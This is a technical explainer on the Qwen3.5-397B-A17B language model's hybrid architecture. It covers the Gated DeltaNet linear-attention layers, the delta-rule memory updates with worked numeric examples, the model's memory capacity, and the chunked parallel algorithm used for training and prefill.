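# The Hybrid Gated DeltaNet and Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Architecture of Qwen3.5

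## Why long texts slow a language model down, and what Alibaba released

The Chinese technology company Alibaba released the large language model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B in February 2026 and let anyone download its weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model has 397 billion of them and uses 17 billion to process each token of text. The usual attention mechanism needs more computation per token as the text gets longer. In three quarters of the model's layers, Alibaba replaced it with linear attention, which needs the same amount of computation per token at any text length.

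A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, compared with 150,000 in the preceding Qwen3 series. According to Alibaba Cloud's release post, *Qwen3.5*, the larger vocabulary makes encoding and decoding 10 to 60 percent more efficient in most languages. Each token therefore tends to carry more text in Qwen3.5 than in Qwen3, so at the same number of tokens per second, Qwen3.5 tends to process more text.

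The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software picks one as the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

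### What softmax attention costs

Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced the standard attention layer for such models in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The layer computes three vectors from each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. A query works like a search term, a key like the label on a folder, and a value like the folder's contents. For the token at position t, the output is

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

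Both sums run over positions 1 to t, and d is the length of a key.

The dot product qₜ·kᵢ measures how well the query matches a key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range when the vectors have many components. The exponential makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them, and the denominator scales the results so that they add up to 1. These last two steps, together called the softmax, can put most of the weight on a single token. If one token scores 10 and a thousand others score 0, the first gets about 96 percent of the weight. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, in units called heads.

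In a full-attention layer, the model compares each token with every earlier token. A text of n tokens therefore needs about n²/2 scores per head, or roughly 540 million for 32,768 tokens. A text eight times as long, at 262,144 tokens, needs 64 times as many scores, or about 34 billion.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A server handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt and can process many of its tokens at once because they are all available from the start. The model then writes the answer in the decode phase, which must go step by step because each new token depends on the ones before it.

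A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. Serving software therefore keeps them in memory, in the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step. Each decode step computes a query, key and value for the newest token only, adds the key and value to the cache, and reads the whole cache to form the weighted sum above. This saves a lot of arithmetic, but the cache grows with every token, so the chip has to fetch more data from memory at each step.

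Memory fetches usually limit decode speed. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while its memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes a second. It can therefore do about 200 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. In prefill, the chip fetches a weight once and applies it to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. In decode for a single user, the chip uses each two-byte weight for only one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte, so its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Work on the KV cache also involves few operations per byte, even where several query heads share one key and so get more use out of each fetch.

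The usual remedy is to serve many users in one batch. The chip fetches the weights once and computes the next token for everybody, and with a large enough batch of short texts arithmetic can become the limit again. But each user has a different conversation, so the users generally cannot share a KV cache. As the texts get longer, reading the caches takes up more of each step. The caches also fill the memory, which caps the size of the batch. Both effects lower decoding throughput, the number of tokens per second that a machine writes for all its users together. (The speed that one user sees is a separate quantity, and a larger batch often makes it worse.)

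The problem is more pressing for models that reason at length before they answer, because they write much of the long text themselves, one decode step at a time. Qwen3.5 reasons this way by default. In the model card, the specification sheet released with the weights, Alibaba's Qwen team advises users who run short of memory to still keep room for at least 128,000 tokens to preserve the model's ability to reason.

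### Linear attention in its simplest form

Linear attention does away with the growing cache by removing the softmax. Without the exponential and the denominator, the weight of token i is just the score kᵢ·qₜ (the constant √d can go too), and the output becomes

oₜ = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Sₜqₜ

The second step only moves the brackets. The query is the same in every term, so it can come out of the sum, which it could not do while an exponential enclosed each score. What remains inside is a matrix S, the recurrent state. Each product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a table in which every entry of the value multiplies every entry of the key, and the layer keeps a running total of these tables:

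Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

After adding a token to the total, the layer can discard that token's key and value. Each decode step updates one matrix and multiplies it by one query, which takes the same time at the 10th token as at the 200,000th.

Each key and value in Qwen3.5's linear-attention layers has 128 numbers, so the state of one head holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. A KV cache storing one such key and value per token would reach that size after 64 tokens and be 4,096 times as large at 262,144 tokens.

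Compressing this much loses information. Suppose for simplicity that values are single numbers, and that a layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The state is now 5·(1, 0) + 10·(0.6, 0.8) = (11, 8). A query of (1, 0) should return 5 but returns 11, because the two keys overlap and 6 of the second value's 10 is added to the answer. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a 128-dimensional space has room for only 128 such directions, and texts run to many thousands of tokens. The plain running sum also never removes anything, so old values accumulate.

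Gated DeltaNet, the linear-attention layer in Qwen3.5, reduces the damage with a better update. It first shrinks the old state, then writes only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. The state still has a fixed size, and *Qwen 3.5 Brings Native Multimodality and Long Context to Small Open Models* lists finding one fact in a very long text and copying an exact sequence among the tasks that suffer under any such limit. Softmax attention is good at these tasks because it keeps every key and can put nearly all its weight on one of them. The hybrid model therefore uses mostly linear-attention layers, with a full-attention layer at regular intervals.

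### The release

Alibaba combined this hybrid with a mixture of experts, which replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many small ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. As a result, the model uses only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters on any one token.

Qwen gives the layout in the model card:

| Property | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|
| Layers | 60, in 15 groups of four |
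| Each group | three Gated DeltaNet layers, then one full-attention layer |
| Total by type | 45 Gated DeltaNet, 15 full attention |
| Feed-forward part | mixture of experts in every layer |
| Hidden size (length of a token's vector between layers) | 4,096 |
| Native context | 262,144 tokens |

Only the 15 full-attention layers need a KV cache. If all 60 layers used full attention with the same heads, the cache would be four times as large.

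Alibaba released the model on 16 February 2026 and described it as taking in text, images and video and producing text (Alibaba, 2026). The news site The Decoder reported in *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight model race...* that the licence is Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. In *Qwen3.5*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) put the download at 807 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter. That is far more than one chip can hold, and Qwen's sample server commands split the model across eight chips.

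Sources use the name Qwen3.5-Plus differently. Alibaba's statement uses it as a second name for the open model, and Caixin Global's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) followed that usage. In the model card, Qwen reserves the name for the version hosted on Alibaba's cloud, which corresponds to the open model but adds built-in tools and a default context of one million tokens. The model card is more specific, and the distinction matters when measuring speed, because the speed of the hosted version depends on Alibaba's hardware and software. Users of the open weights can also extend the context to 1,010,000 tokens by rescaling how the model encodes positions. Qwen recommends this only for texts that need it, because commonly used software applies the same rescaling to short texts and may make the model worse on them.

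Smaller models followed within weeks. Qwen (2026) dates three of them to 24 February, with 122, 35 and 27 billion parameters, and four more to 2 March, ranging from 9 billion down to 0.8 billion. NVIDIA's *Qwen 3.5 / 3.6* confirms that all eight sizes mix Gated DeltaNet with full attention, but five of them have ordinary feed-forward networks where the large model has experts. Qwen's model cards show 32 layers in the 9-billion model, arranged in eight groups of the same three-to-one pattern, and 64 layers in sixteen groups in the 27-billion model. Researchers can use the five models without experts to study the hybrid attention on its own, and these models are small enough for a modest laboratory to work with.

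### From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 and beyond

The Qwen3 models of 2025 used full attention throughout. The Korean-language review *Qwen3.5 아키텍처 종합 리뷰* points out that every layer in the published code for the mixture-of-experts versions contains the same softmax attention module. Alibaba moved away from this design on 11 September 2025 with Qwen3-Next, a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Alibaba Cloud's accompanying post, *Qwen3-Next*, described linear attention as fast but weak at recall, and standard attention as compute-intensive and slow. It reported that a three-to-one mix of the two had consistently beaten models built from either alone, but gave no scores or model sizes for the comparison.

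The team trained Qwen3-Next as a trial, using 15 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens it had used for Qwen3. It reported that training took 9.3 percent of the compute used for Qwen3-32B, an older model that Qwen3-Next outscored on most benchmarks. In the post, the team said it planned to refine the architecture into Qwen3.5.

Five months later, the attention design had hardly changed. The documentation of MaxText, a library for training language models, describes both the Gated DeltaNet layer and the full-attention layer of Qwen3.5 as identical to those of Qwen3-Next. Documentation from Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, also describes this reuse. Experiments on Qwen3-Next's layers are therefore fairly direct evidence about Qwen3.5, though Qwen3.5 has about five times as many parameters and Alibaba trained it on images and video as well as text.

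Later Qwen models have kept the linear-attention layers. Qwen3.6, released in April 2026, reused the Qwen3.5 architecture unchanged. In August, Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of the Qwen4 design. PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, says the model pairs Gated DeltaNet with a new sparse attention, a mechanism that compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports the same pairing in Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's most capable model at its launch in November. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes the newest open model of the line as also combining linear and sparse attention, which reduces the memory needed for long texts. Alibaba was evidently satisfied enough with Gated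 DeltaNet to build its next generation on it and work on the remaining compute-heavy layers. This commercial judgement deserves some weight because the people who made it had access to a lot of unpublished data, but it doesn't measure what the design gains or loses.

The release's benchmark scores give limited evidence of whether the hybrid keeps the quality that full attention would have given the same model. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Alibaba Cloud reported 68.7 for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the same score as the older and larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On the long-text benchmark LongBench v2, it reported 63.2 against 60.6. These are good results for a model in which 45 of 60 layers carry the distant text only as a fixed-size state. But Alibaba also changed the training data, and it credited the gains from the later stages of training mainly to a large expansion of reinforcement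 learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Better training could hide a loss from the attention design. The speed figures have a similar weakness, because Alibaba's claim of 8.6 times the decoding throughput at 32,000 tokens of context, and 19 times at 256,000, is relative to Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters. It also remains unclear whether the hybrid delivers the speed on machines that Alibaba does not run.

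## The gated delta rule: how a fixed-size memory is written and read

In 45 of Qwen3.5's 60 layers, each head condenses the earlier text into one fixed-size matrix S. How much of that text the layer can recover depends on the rule that updates S at each token. Researchers arrived at Qwen's rule by fixing two faults in the plain running sum, which never discards anything and adds new values to old ones instead of replacing them.

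Here S has a row for each component of a value and a column for each component of a key, so a head writes by adding vkᵀ and reads by computing Sq. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), which introduced Gated DeltaNet, uses the same convention. Qwen's papers and code store the transpose of S, which reverses the order of the products but gives the same results. We also assume that every key has length 1, as it does in Qwen3.5.

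### From a running sum to a correction

The additive rule is Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ. Suppose a head has stored several pairs this way. Reading with one of the stored keys, kⱼ, gives

Skⱼ = vⱼ + Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ·kⱼ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is the interference from keys that are not at right angles to kⱼ, as *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) points out. The overlap between two random keys with 128 components is typically about 0.09, positive or negative. These errors accumulate, so after 128 random pairs the interference is typically as large as the value itself.

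One remedy is to let old content fade. Mamba2, a recurrent language-model design from 2024, multiplies the whole state by a number between 0 and 1 before each write:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

With α fixed at 0.99, a stored value halves in 69 tokens. At 0.9999, this takes about 6,900 tokens. The model computes α from each token, so it can learn to keep the state through a long passage and drop it when the subject changes. Yang and colleagues object that α shrinks every association equally, so the head can't remove one outdated value without weakening all the others.

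The delta rule is more selective. It first reads what the state already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The write strength β lies between 0 and 1. After the write, the key returns (1 − β) times its old answer plus β times the new value. If a text presents the same key-value pair twice, the additive rule stores it at double size, whereas the delta rule at full strength (β = 1) changes nothing the second time, because the key already returns that value. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) uses this case to explain why the delta rule makes a better key-value memory. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) traces the rule to Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff's work of 1960, and its use in linear attention to a 2021 paper by Imanol Schlag and colleagues. Linear attention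 with this update is called DeltaNet.

Multiplying out the brackets gives a second form of the same update, where I is the identity matrix:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The bracket scales whatever the state holds along the direction of kₜ by 1 − β and leaves everything at right angles to kₜ alone. DeltaNet therefore erases along only one direction per token. Yang and colleagues argue that this is too slow when the context switches and most of the state is suddenly irrelevant. Their gated delta rule adds the decay from Mamba2:

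**Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ**

With α near 0 the head clears its memory at once, and with α near 1 the update becomes the pure delta rule. Qwen's paper on a later model, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), splits the calculation into steps that are easier to follow. In the orientation used here, they are:

1. Shrink the state: S̃ = αₜSₜ₋₁
2. Find what is missing for the new key: e = vₜ − S̃kₜ
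3. Write the correction: Sₜ = S̃ + βₜekₜᵀ
4. Read with the query: oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The head computes the error after the decay, so a write at full strength stores exactly vₜ, regardless of α. It reads the memory last, which lets a token retrieve the value it has just written.

### An example with two keys

In a small example, keys have two components and values are single numbers, so S is a single row. Storing 3 under the key (1, 0) gives S = (3, 0). The next write stores 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6.

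The additive rule adds 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which makes S = (6, 4). A query of (0.6, 0.8) then returns 6 · 0.6 + 4 · 0.8 = 6.8, although the stored value was 5.

The delta rule with α = β = 1 first reads the state with the new key, which gives 3 · 0.6 = 1.8. The new value, 5, is 3.2 more than that, so the rule adds 3.2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56) to the state, giving S = (4.92, 2.56). The query (0.6, 0.8) then returns 4.92 · 0.6 + 2.56 · 0.8 = 5, as it should, but the query (1, 0) returns 4.92 instead of 3.

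Other settings for the write of 5 give these results:

| Rule for writing 5 | S afterwards | Answer for (1, 0); correct is 3 | Answer for (0.6, 0.8); correct is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |
| Additive with decay, α = 0.9 | (5.7, 4) | 5.7 | 6.62 |
| Delta, β = 1 | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |
| Delta, β = 0.5 | (3.96, 1.28) | 3.96 | 3.4 |
| Gated delta, α = 0.9, β = 1 | (4.73, 2.70) | 4.73 | 5 |

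A full-strength write makes the answer exact for the current key but doesn't guarantee the answer for any other key. Correcting an error e at key k changes the answer at another key k′ by βe(k·k′), here 3.2 · 0.6 = 1.92. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* attributes this interference to overlap between keys under both the additive rule and the delta rule. Under either rule, a write leaves an older association unchanged only if the old and new keys are at right angles. The paper proposes an update that also preserves the older association when the values are at right angles. Halving β halves the change to the older association, but the new value is then written at half strength.

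The delta rule works best when a text replaces one value with another, as when a program assigns a new number to a variable. If a memory stores 3 and then 5 under the same key (1, 0), it returns 8 with the additive rule and 5 with the delta rule.

### The same update as a step of learning

The delta rule is also one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Treat S as the weights of a tiny network that should turn the key k into the value v, and measure its error as

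L(S) = ½‖Sk − v‖²

The gradient of this error with respect to S is (Sk − v)kᵀ. Moving S against the gradient with step size β gives S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ, which is the delta rule. So β acts as a learning rate that the model chooses afresh at every token. The decay α corresponds to weight decay, the common practice of shrinking a network's weights slightly at each training step. To be exact, the gated rule shrinks the state first and takes the gradient there:

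Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ − βₜ∇L(αₜSₜ₋₁)

All this happens while the model processes a text. The 397 billion trained parameters stay as they are, and only the recurrent states change.

This view helps explain the wrong answer of 4.92. The state S = (3, 4) would return 3 for (1, 0) and 5 for (0.6, 0.8), so the memory can hold both pairs. The delta rule does not reach that state because it takes a single step on the newest pair and never returns to older ones. If it alternated between writing the two pairs, the remaining error would fall to 36 percent of its size with every round, and S would approach (3, 4). Yang and colleagues mention a design, the Mesa layer, that minimises the error summed over all the pairs so far, which would give the right answer for both keys in this example. They also warn that such richer updates need workarounds because they are harder to compute efficiently.

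### How much a state can hold

Even with a perfect update rule, the memory has limited capacity. To store m pairs exactly, the head needs one matrix S that satisfies Skᵢ = vᵢ for every pair. *ATLAS* (2025) treats this as a system of linear equations and ties the capacity to the number of linearly independent keys, where no key is a weighted sum of the others. A 128-dimensional space can hold at most 128 such keys. Once there are 128, any further key is a weighted sum of them, and S must return the same weighted sum of their values.

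The memory in the two-component example is full after two pairs. With S = (3, 4), a third key (0.8, 0.6) already returns 3 · 0.8 + 4 · 0.6 = 4.8, though nothing has been stored under it. Storing 7 under that key would make at least one of the two earlier answers wrong. Qwen3.5's linear-attention keys have 128 components, so a single state can hold at most 128 independent associations exactly.

The limit of 128 pairs is a maximum, and the delta rule usually stores fewer exactly. Independent keys are enough for exact storage, but writing all 128 pairs in one pass without disturbing earlier ones requires keys at right angles to each other. With random keys and full-strength writes, each new write removes on average 1/128 of what remains of an old value, so about half is left after 88 writes and 37 percent after 128. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes the same process, in which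 writes past capacity overwrite older ones along the key directions they share, and the state can no longer reproduce a distant pair exactly.

A trained model may do much better than these random numbers. It can learn keys that rarely clash, and it can set β close to 0 for tokens that are not worth storing. At β = 0.01, it would take about 8,900 writes to halve an old value. A somewhat inexact value is also often enough for the model to produce the right word. But the model cannot store an arbitrary list of several hundred independent items in one state and return every item exactly.

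Decay makes room for new pairs by weakening old ones, but it doesn't raise the limit. *Integral DeltaNet* derives the resulting trade-off between memory collisions and forgetting. Several newer designs give the head finer control. Kimi Delta Attention, as *KDA+* (2026) explains, replaces the single α with a separate decay factor for each component of the key, so a head can forget in some directions and remember in others. GDN2, a variant discussed in *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026), uses separate controls for erasing and writing, where Gated DeltaNet uses β for both. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* instead keeps a small, bounded cache of exact keys and values for the tokens that caused the largest corrections. Qwen3.5 has none of these additions and depends on its full-attention layers for exact retrieval.

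### The layer as Qwen builds it

The recurrence is only the core of the layer, which Qwen3.5 takes from Qwen3-Next. The main change in Hugging Face's source code is how the layer lays out its first matrices, which does not affect the mathematics.

The layer starts from a normalised vector x of 4,096 numbers for each token and multiplies it by learned matrices. With the head counts that Qwen lists in the model card, the products are:

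| Product | Numbers per token | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2,048 | 16 heads of 128 |
| Keys | 2,048 | 16 heads of 128 |
| Values | 8,192 | 64 heads of 128 |
| z | 8,192 | output gate |
| b | 64 | write strength, one per value head |
| a | 64 | decay, one per value head |

**Short convolution.** Queries, keys and values next go through a convolution of width 4. In each of the 12,288 channels separately, the layer replaces the current token's number with a weighted sum of that number and those of the three preceding tokens. A token's key can then reflect the preceding token while its value reflects the current one, which lets a head store what followed a given word. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes the step as giving the layer a built-in preference for local patterns before it compresses anything. During decode, the software keeps the last few inputs in a small buffer,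 also of fixed size.

The layer then applies the SiLU function, SiLU(u) = u · σ(u). The sigmoid σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards 0.

**Length of keys and queries.** The layer divides each query and key by its own length (L2 normalisation). Normalising the keys helps keep the state stable. The delta rule multiplies the content along a key by 1 − β‖k‖², which lies between 0 and 1 when the key has length 1. With a key of length 2 and β = 0.9, the factor would be −2.6, and repeated writes to that key could make the state explode. The code also divides queries by √128, but this has almost no effect on the result because a later normalisation removes the overall scale.

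**The two gates of the update.** The layer computes write strength and decay from the token as

βₜ = σ(bₜ)

αₜ = exp(−A · softplus(aₜ + c)), where softplus(u) = ln(1 + eᵘ)

Each value head has its own learned constants A and c. Both A and softplus are always positive, so α falls between 0 and 1. The state is cleared when a is large and positive, and preserved when a is strongly negative. If A · softplus(a + c) is 0.001, α is about 0.999 and the head loses half its old content in roughly 690 tokens. NVIDIA advises in its Qwen3-Next documentation keeping the learned constants in 32-bit precision, because rounding them changes the decay rate and the recurrence compounds this error over the whole text.

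Yang and colleagues note that a model could let β range up to 2. The factor 1 − β could then be negative, so a write could reverse the sign of stored content. This helps with tracking a changing state, such as whether a lamp is on after a series of switch flips. In Qwen3.5, the sigmoid keeps β below 1, so a single head cannot reverse its content this way.

**Shared queries and keys.** There are 64 value heads but only 16 query-key heads, so the code repeats each query and key for four value heads. Each value head has its own 128 × 128 state, α and β, so one head could keep the content stored under a shared key for thousands of tokens while another drops it after ten. Together, the four heads in a group can store 512 numbers under one key, but they are limited to the same 128 independent keys. Other groups use different keys, so this limit applies to each state, not to the whole layer.

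The layer then runs the gated delta rule in all 64 heads. During decode, it follows the four steps above one token at a time. For a prompt, the code uses an equivalent algorithm that processes tokens in chunks.

Each head outputs 128 numbers. The layer divides them by their root mean square, which evens out differences in size between outputs from an almost empty state and a full one, and then multiplies them by learned weights. It multiplies each result by a gate computed from z, and a final matrix turns the 8,192 gated numbers from all the heads back into 4,096. The model adds these to the token's vector.

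The released Qwen3.5 uses the original gate, SiLU(z), as described by Yang and colleagues. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* later replaces it with the sigmoid σ(z) and reports consistent improvements. For z = 4, SiLU multiplies the output by 3.93 and the sigmoid by 0.98; for z = −1, only SiLU reverses its sign. The evidence that Qwen3.5 uses SiLU comes from code and documentation. The Qwen3-Next code, which Huawei has republished in a version for its own chips, multiplies the normalised output by SiLU(z), and Hugging Face's Qwen3.5 layer inherits that operation. A faster version of the step takes the function's name from the model's configuration, where Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives SiLU as the default. The separate library mllm also implements Qwen3.5's gate as SiLU.

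### Cost, recall and what remains open

The equations fix the cost of the recurrence. For each token, a head passes over its 16,384 state entries about four times: to shrink them, read with the key, write, and read with the query. For 64 heads this comes to about 4.2 million multiplications, whether the text has a hundred tokens or 200,000. A full-attention layer in Qwen3.5 has 32 query heads of 256 components and needs 16,384 multiplications for every token in its cache. It reaches 4.2 million at 256 tokens and 4.3 billion at 262,144 tokens, about a thousand times the cost of the recurrence. (Both kinds of layer also multiply by large weight matrices, but that part of the cost doesn't depend on the length of the text.)

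A single 128-column state also cannot store 129 arbitrary, independent values exactly, however the model is trained. Both results follow from the shape of S and the form of the update, so they hold for Qwen3.5 without any measurement.

The algebra is of very little use for predicting how well the trained model works, because that depends on the keys the model learns, when it writes or forgets, and how much of the text it needs later. Even the effect of decay varies with the text. Yang and colleagues found that, in small models, decay hurt retention when the filler was repetitive and helped when the filler was real essays. Qwen3.5 can also use its 15 full-attention layers to look up what the recurrent states have lost. The algebra can't be used to calculate how often this prevents a wrong answer, so the evidence on quality has to come from trained models.

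## Computing the recurrence in parallel

The gated delta rule needs the state after one token before it can process the next. This does not slow decoding, but in training and prefill, where all the tokens are available at once, processing them one by one would leave most of a GPU idle. Software for Gated DeltaNet therefore splits the text into chunks, usually of 64 tokens, and does most of the work inside each chunk as matrix multiplication. The results are the same as those of token-by-token processing, apart from rounding.

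### Why one token at a time is slow

Processing a prompt of 262,144 tokens one at a time would take 262,144 sequential steps. Each step multiplies a matrix by a vector and adds the outer product of two vectors. These operations are poorly suited to tensor cores, the units that multiply whole matrices and provide the H200's 990 trillion operations a second. The chip's general-purpose units provide about 67 trillion. The chip can process different heads and texts in parallel, but there are often too few of them to use its full capacity.

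Training also uses a lot of memory, because computing the gradients requires the intermediate states again. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Qwen3.5 has 64 states of 16,384 numbers each, which together take about 2 megabytes in 16-bit precision. Storing them for each of 4,096 tokens would take 8.6 gigabytes per layer. A parallel scan combines the updates in a tree and needs far fewer sequential steps, but it still has to produce a state for every token.

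*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) solved both problems for the delta rule without decay. Earlier training code for DeltaNet was strictly sequential.

### From 64 updates to a few matrices

Call the state at the start of a chunk S, number the chunk's tokens from 1 to C, and leave out the decay for now. Each update multiplies the old state by I − βkkᵀ, so by token r these factors have built up to

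Pᵣ = (I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ)(I − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ) ··· (I − βᵣkᵣkᵣᵀ)

For two tokens, multiplying out gives

I − β₁k₁k₁ᵀ − β₂k₂k₂ᵀ + β₁β₂(k₁·k₂)k₁k₂ᵀ

The last two terms both end in k₂ᵀ, so they merge. The product becomes I − w₁k₁ᵀ − w₂k₂ᵀ, with w₁ = β₁k₁ and w₂ = β₂(k₂ − w₁(k₁·k₂)). The same merging works for every further token:

Pᵣ = I − Σᵢ wᵢkᵢᵀ, where wᵣ = βᵣ(kᵣ − Σᵢ wᵢ(kᵢ·kᵣ))

The first sum runs up to r and the second up to r − 1. This is the compact WY form, a technique from the 1980s for products of reflection matrices. It replaces a 128 × 128 matrix at each position with one extra vector of 128 numbers.

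The new values follow the same pattern:

uᵣ = βᵣ(vᵣ − Σᵢ uᵢ(kᵢ·kᵣ))

Here uᵣ is the correction that the delta rule would write at token r if the chunk had started with an empty state. If the starting state S is not empty, it may already return a value for these keys, and Swᵣ adjusts for that. The true correction is dᵣ = uᵣ − Swᵣ, and the state after token r is S + Σᵢ dᵢkᵢᵀ. This is the running sum of linear attention, with corrected values in place of the originals.

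The formulas for w and u still go token by token, but for the whole chunk they amount to two systems of linear equations:

(I + L)U = BV and (I + L)W = BK

The rows of U, V, W and K are the vectors u, v, w and k of the 64 tokens, and B is a diagonal matrix of write strengths. L holds βᵣ(kᵣ·kᵢ) below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so both systems are triangular and substitution from the top row down solves them. The same 64 × 64 inverse solves both. Neither system contains S, so the GPU can solve them for all chunks of the text at once. Only the step that carries S from one chunk to the next must run in order, and a text of 262,144 tokens has 4,096 such steps.

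Decay enters through the running product γᵣ = α₁α₂···αᵣ, the fraction of the starting state that survives to token r. A correction written at token i has shrunk by γᵣ/γᵢ by then. In the Gated DeltaNet paper, Yang and colleagues prove by induction that the construction still holds with these factors in place. The entries of L become βᵣ(γᵣ/γᵢ)(kᵣ·kᵢ), and the full algorithm for a chunk is:

1. T = (I + L)⁻¹B
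2. U = TV and W = TGK
3. D = U − WSᵀ
4. S_next = γ_C S + DᵀK′
5. O = GQSᵀ + (QKᵀ ⊙ Γ)D

| Matrix | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Q, K, V | 64 × 128 | one query, key or value per row |
| B, G | 64 × 64, diagonal | write strengths βᵣ; running products γᵣ |
| L, T | 64 × 64, lower triangular | overlaps between keys; the scaled inverse |
| Γ | 64 × 64, lower triangular | γᵣ/γᵢ for i up to r, otherwise 0 |
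| U, W, D | 64 × 128 | the parts of the correction; the corrections themselves |
| K′ | 64 × 128 | keys scaled by γ_C/γᵣ |
| S, S_next | 128 × 128 | state before and after the chunk |
| O | 64 × 128 | outputs |

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two matrices. In the output formula, the first term reads the state left by earlier chunks, and the second compares the chunk's tokens with each other, much as attention does but without the softmax. The Gated DeltaNet paper prints this formula with a mask of ones and zeros in place of Γ. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's formula for linear attention with decay uses Γ.

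### A chunk of two tokens

A small example shows that both routes give the same answer. As before, keys have two components and values are single numbers. The starting state is (2, 1), α is 0.5 and β is 1 for both tokens. The first token stores 3 under (1, 0), and the second stores 5 under (0.6, 0.8).

In the step-by-step computation, the first token's update shrinks the state to (1, 0.5), reads 1, and adds the missing 2 to the first coordinate, giving (3, 0.5). The second token's update shrinks the state to (1.5, 0.25), reads 1.1, and adds 3.9 · (0.6, 0.8), giving a final state of (3.84, 3.37).

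For the parallel route, γ is 0.5 and then 0.25. The only nonzero entry of L is 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.3. Solving the two systems gives U = (3, 4.1), and W has the rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.2). The starting state returns 1 and 0.2 for these rows, so the corrections are 3 − 1 = 2 and 4.1 − 0.2 = 3.9, the same as before. The new state is

0.25 · (2, 1) + 0.5 · 2 · (1, 0) + 3.9 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3.84, 3.37)

A query of (1, 0) at the second token should return 3.84, and the output formula gives 0.5 + 1 + 2.34 = 3.84. With the plain mask, the middle term would be 2 and the total would be 4.84.

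### Counting the operations

For one head, a chunk length of 64 and a dimension of 128, the multiplications per chunk are:

| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| KKᵀ and QKᵀ | 1.05 million |
| Triangular inverse | 0.04 million |
| U and W | 1.05 million |
| Reading the old state with W and Q | 2.10 million |
| Output from within the chunk | 0.52 million |
| New state | 1.05 million |
| Total | 5.81 million |

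The chunked method needs about 91,000 multiplications per token, compared with 65,536 for the four passes over the state in the step-by-step form. It does 39 percent more arithmetic but is still faster, because nearly all of that arithmetic can run on tensor cores.

With chunk length C and dimension d, each token takes roughly 3d² + 5Cd + C²/6 multiplications. Doubling the chunk length from 64 to 128 tokens would halve the number of sequential steps but raise the arithmetic to about 134,000 multiplications per token. Treating the whole text as one chunk would bring back attention's quadratic growth in computation and add a matrix inverse whose computation grows with the cube of the length. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) supports a chunk length of 64 because tensor cores work in multiples of 16 and a 64 × 64 table fits in the chip's fast memory.

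A softmax head of the same dimension needs 256 multiplications for each pair of tokens:

| Tokens in the text | Gated DeltaNet head, chunked | Full-attention head | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.37 billion | 2.1 billion | 6 |
| 32,768 | 3.0 billion | 137 billion | 46 |
| 262,144 | 24 billion | 8,800 billion | 370 |

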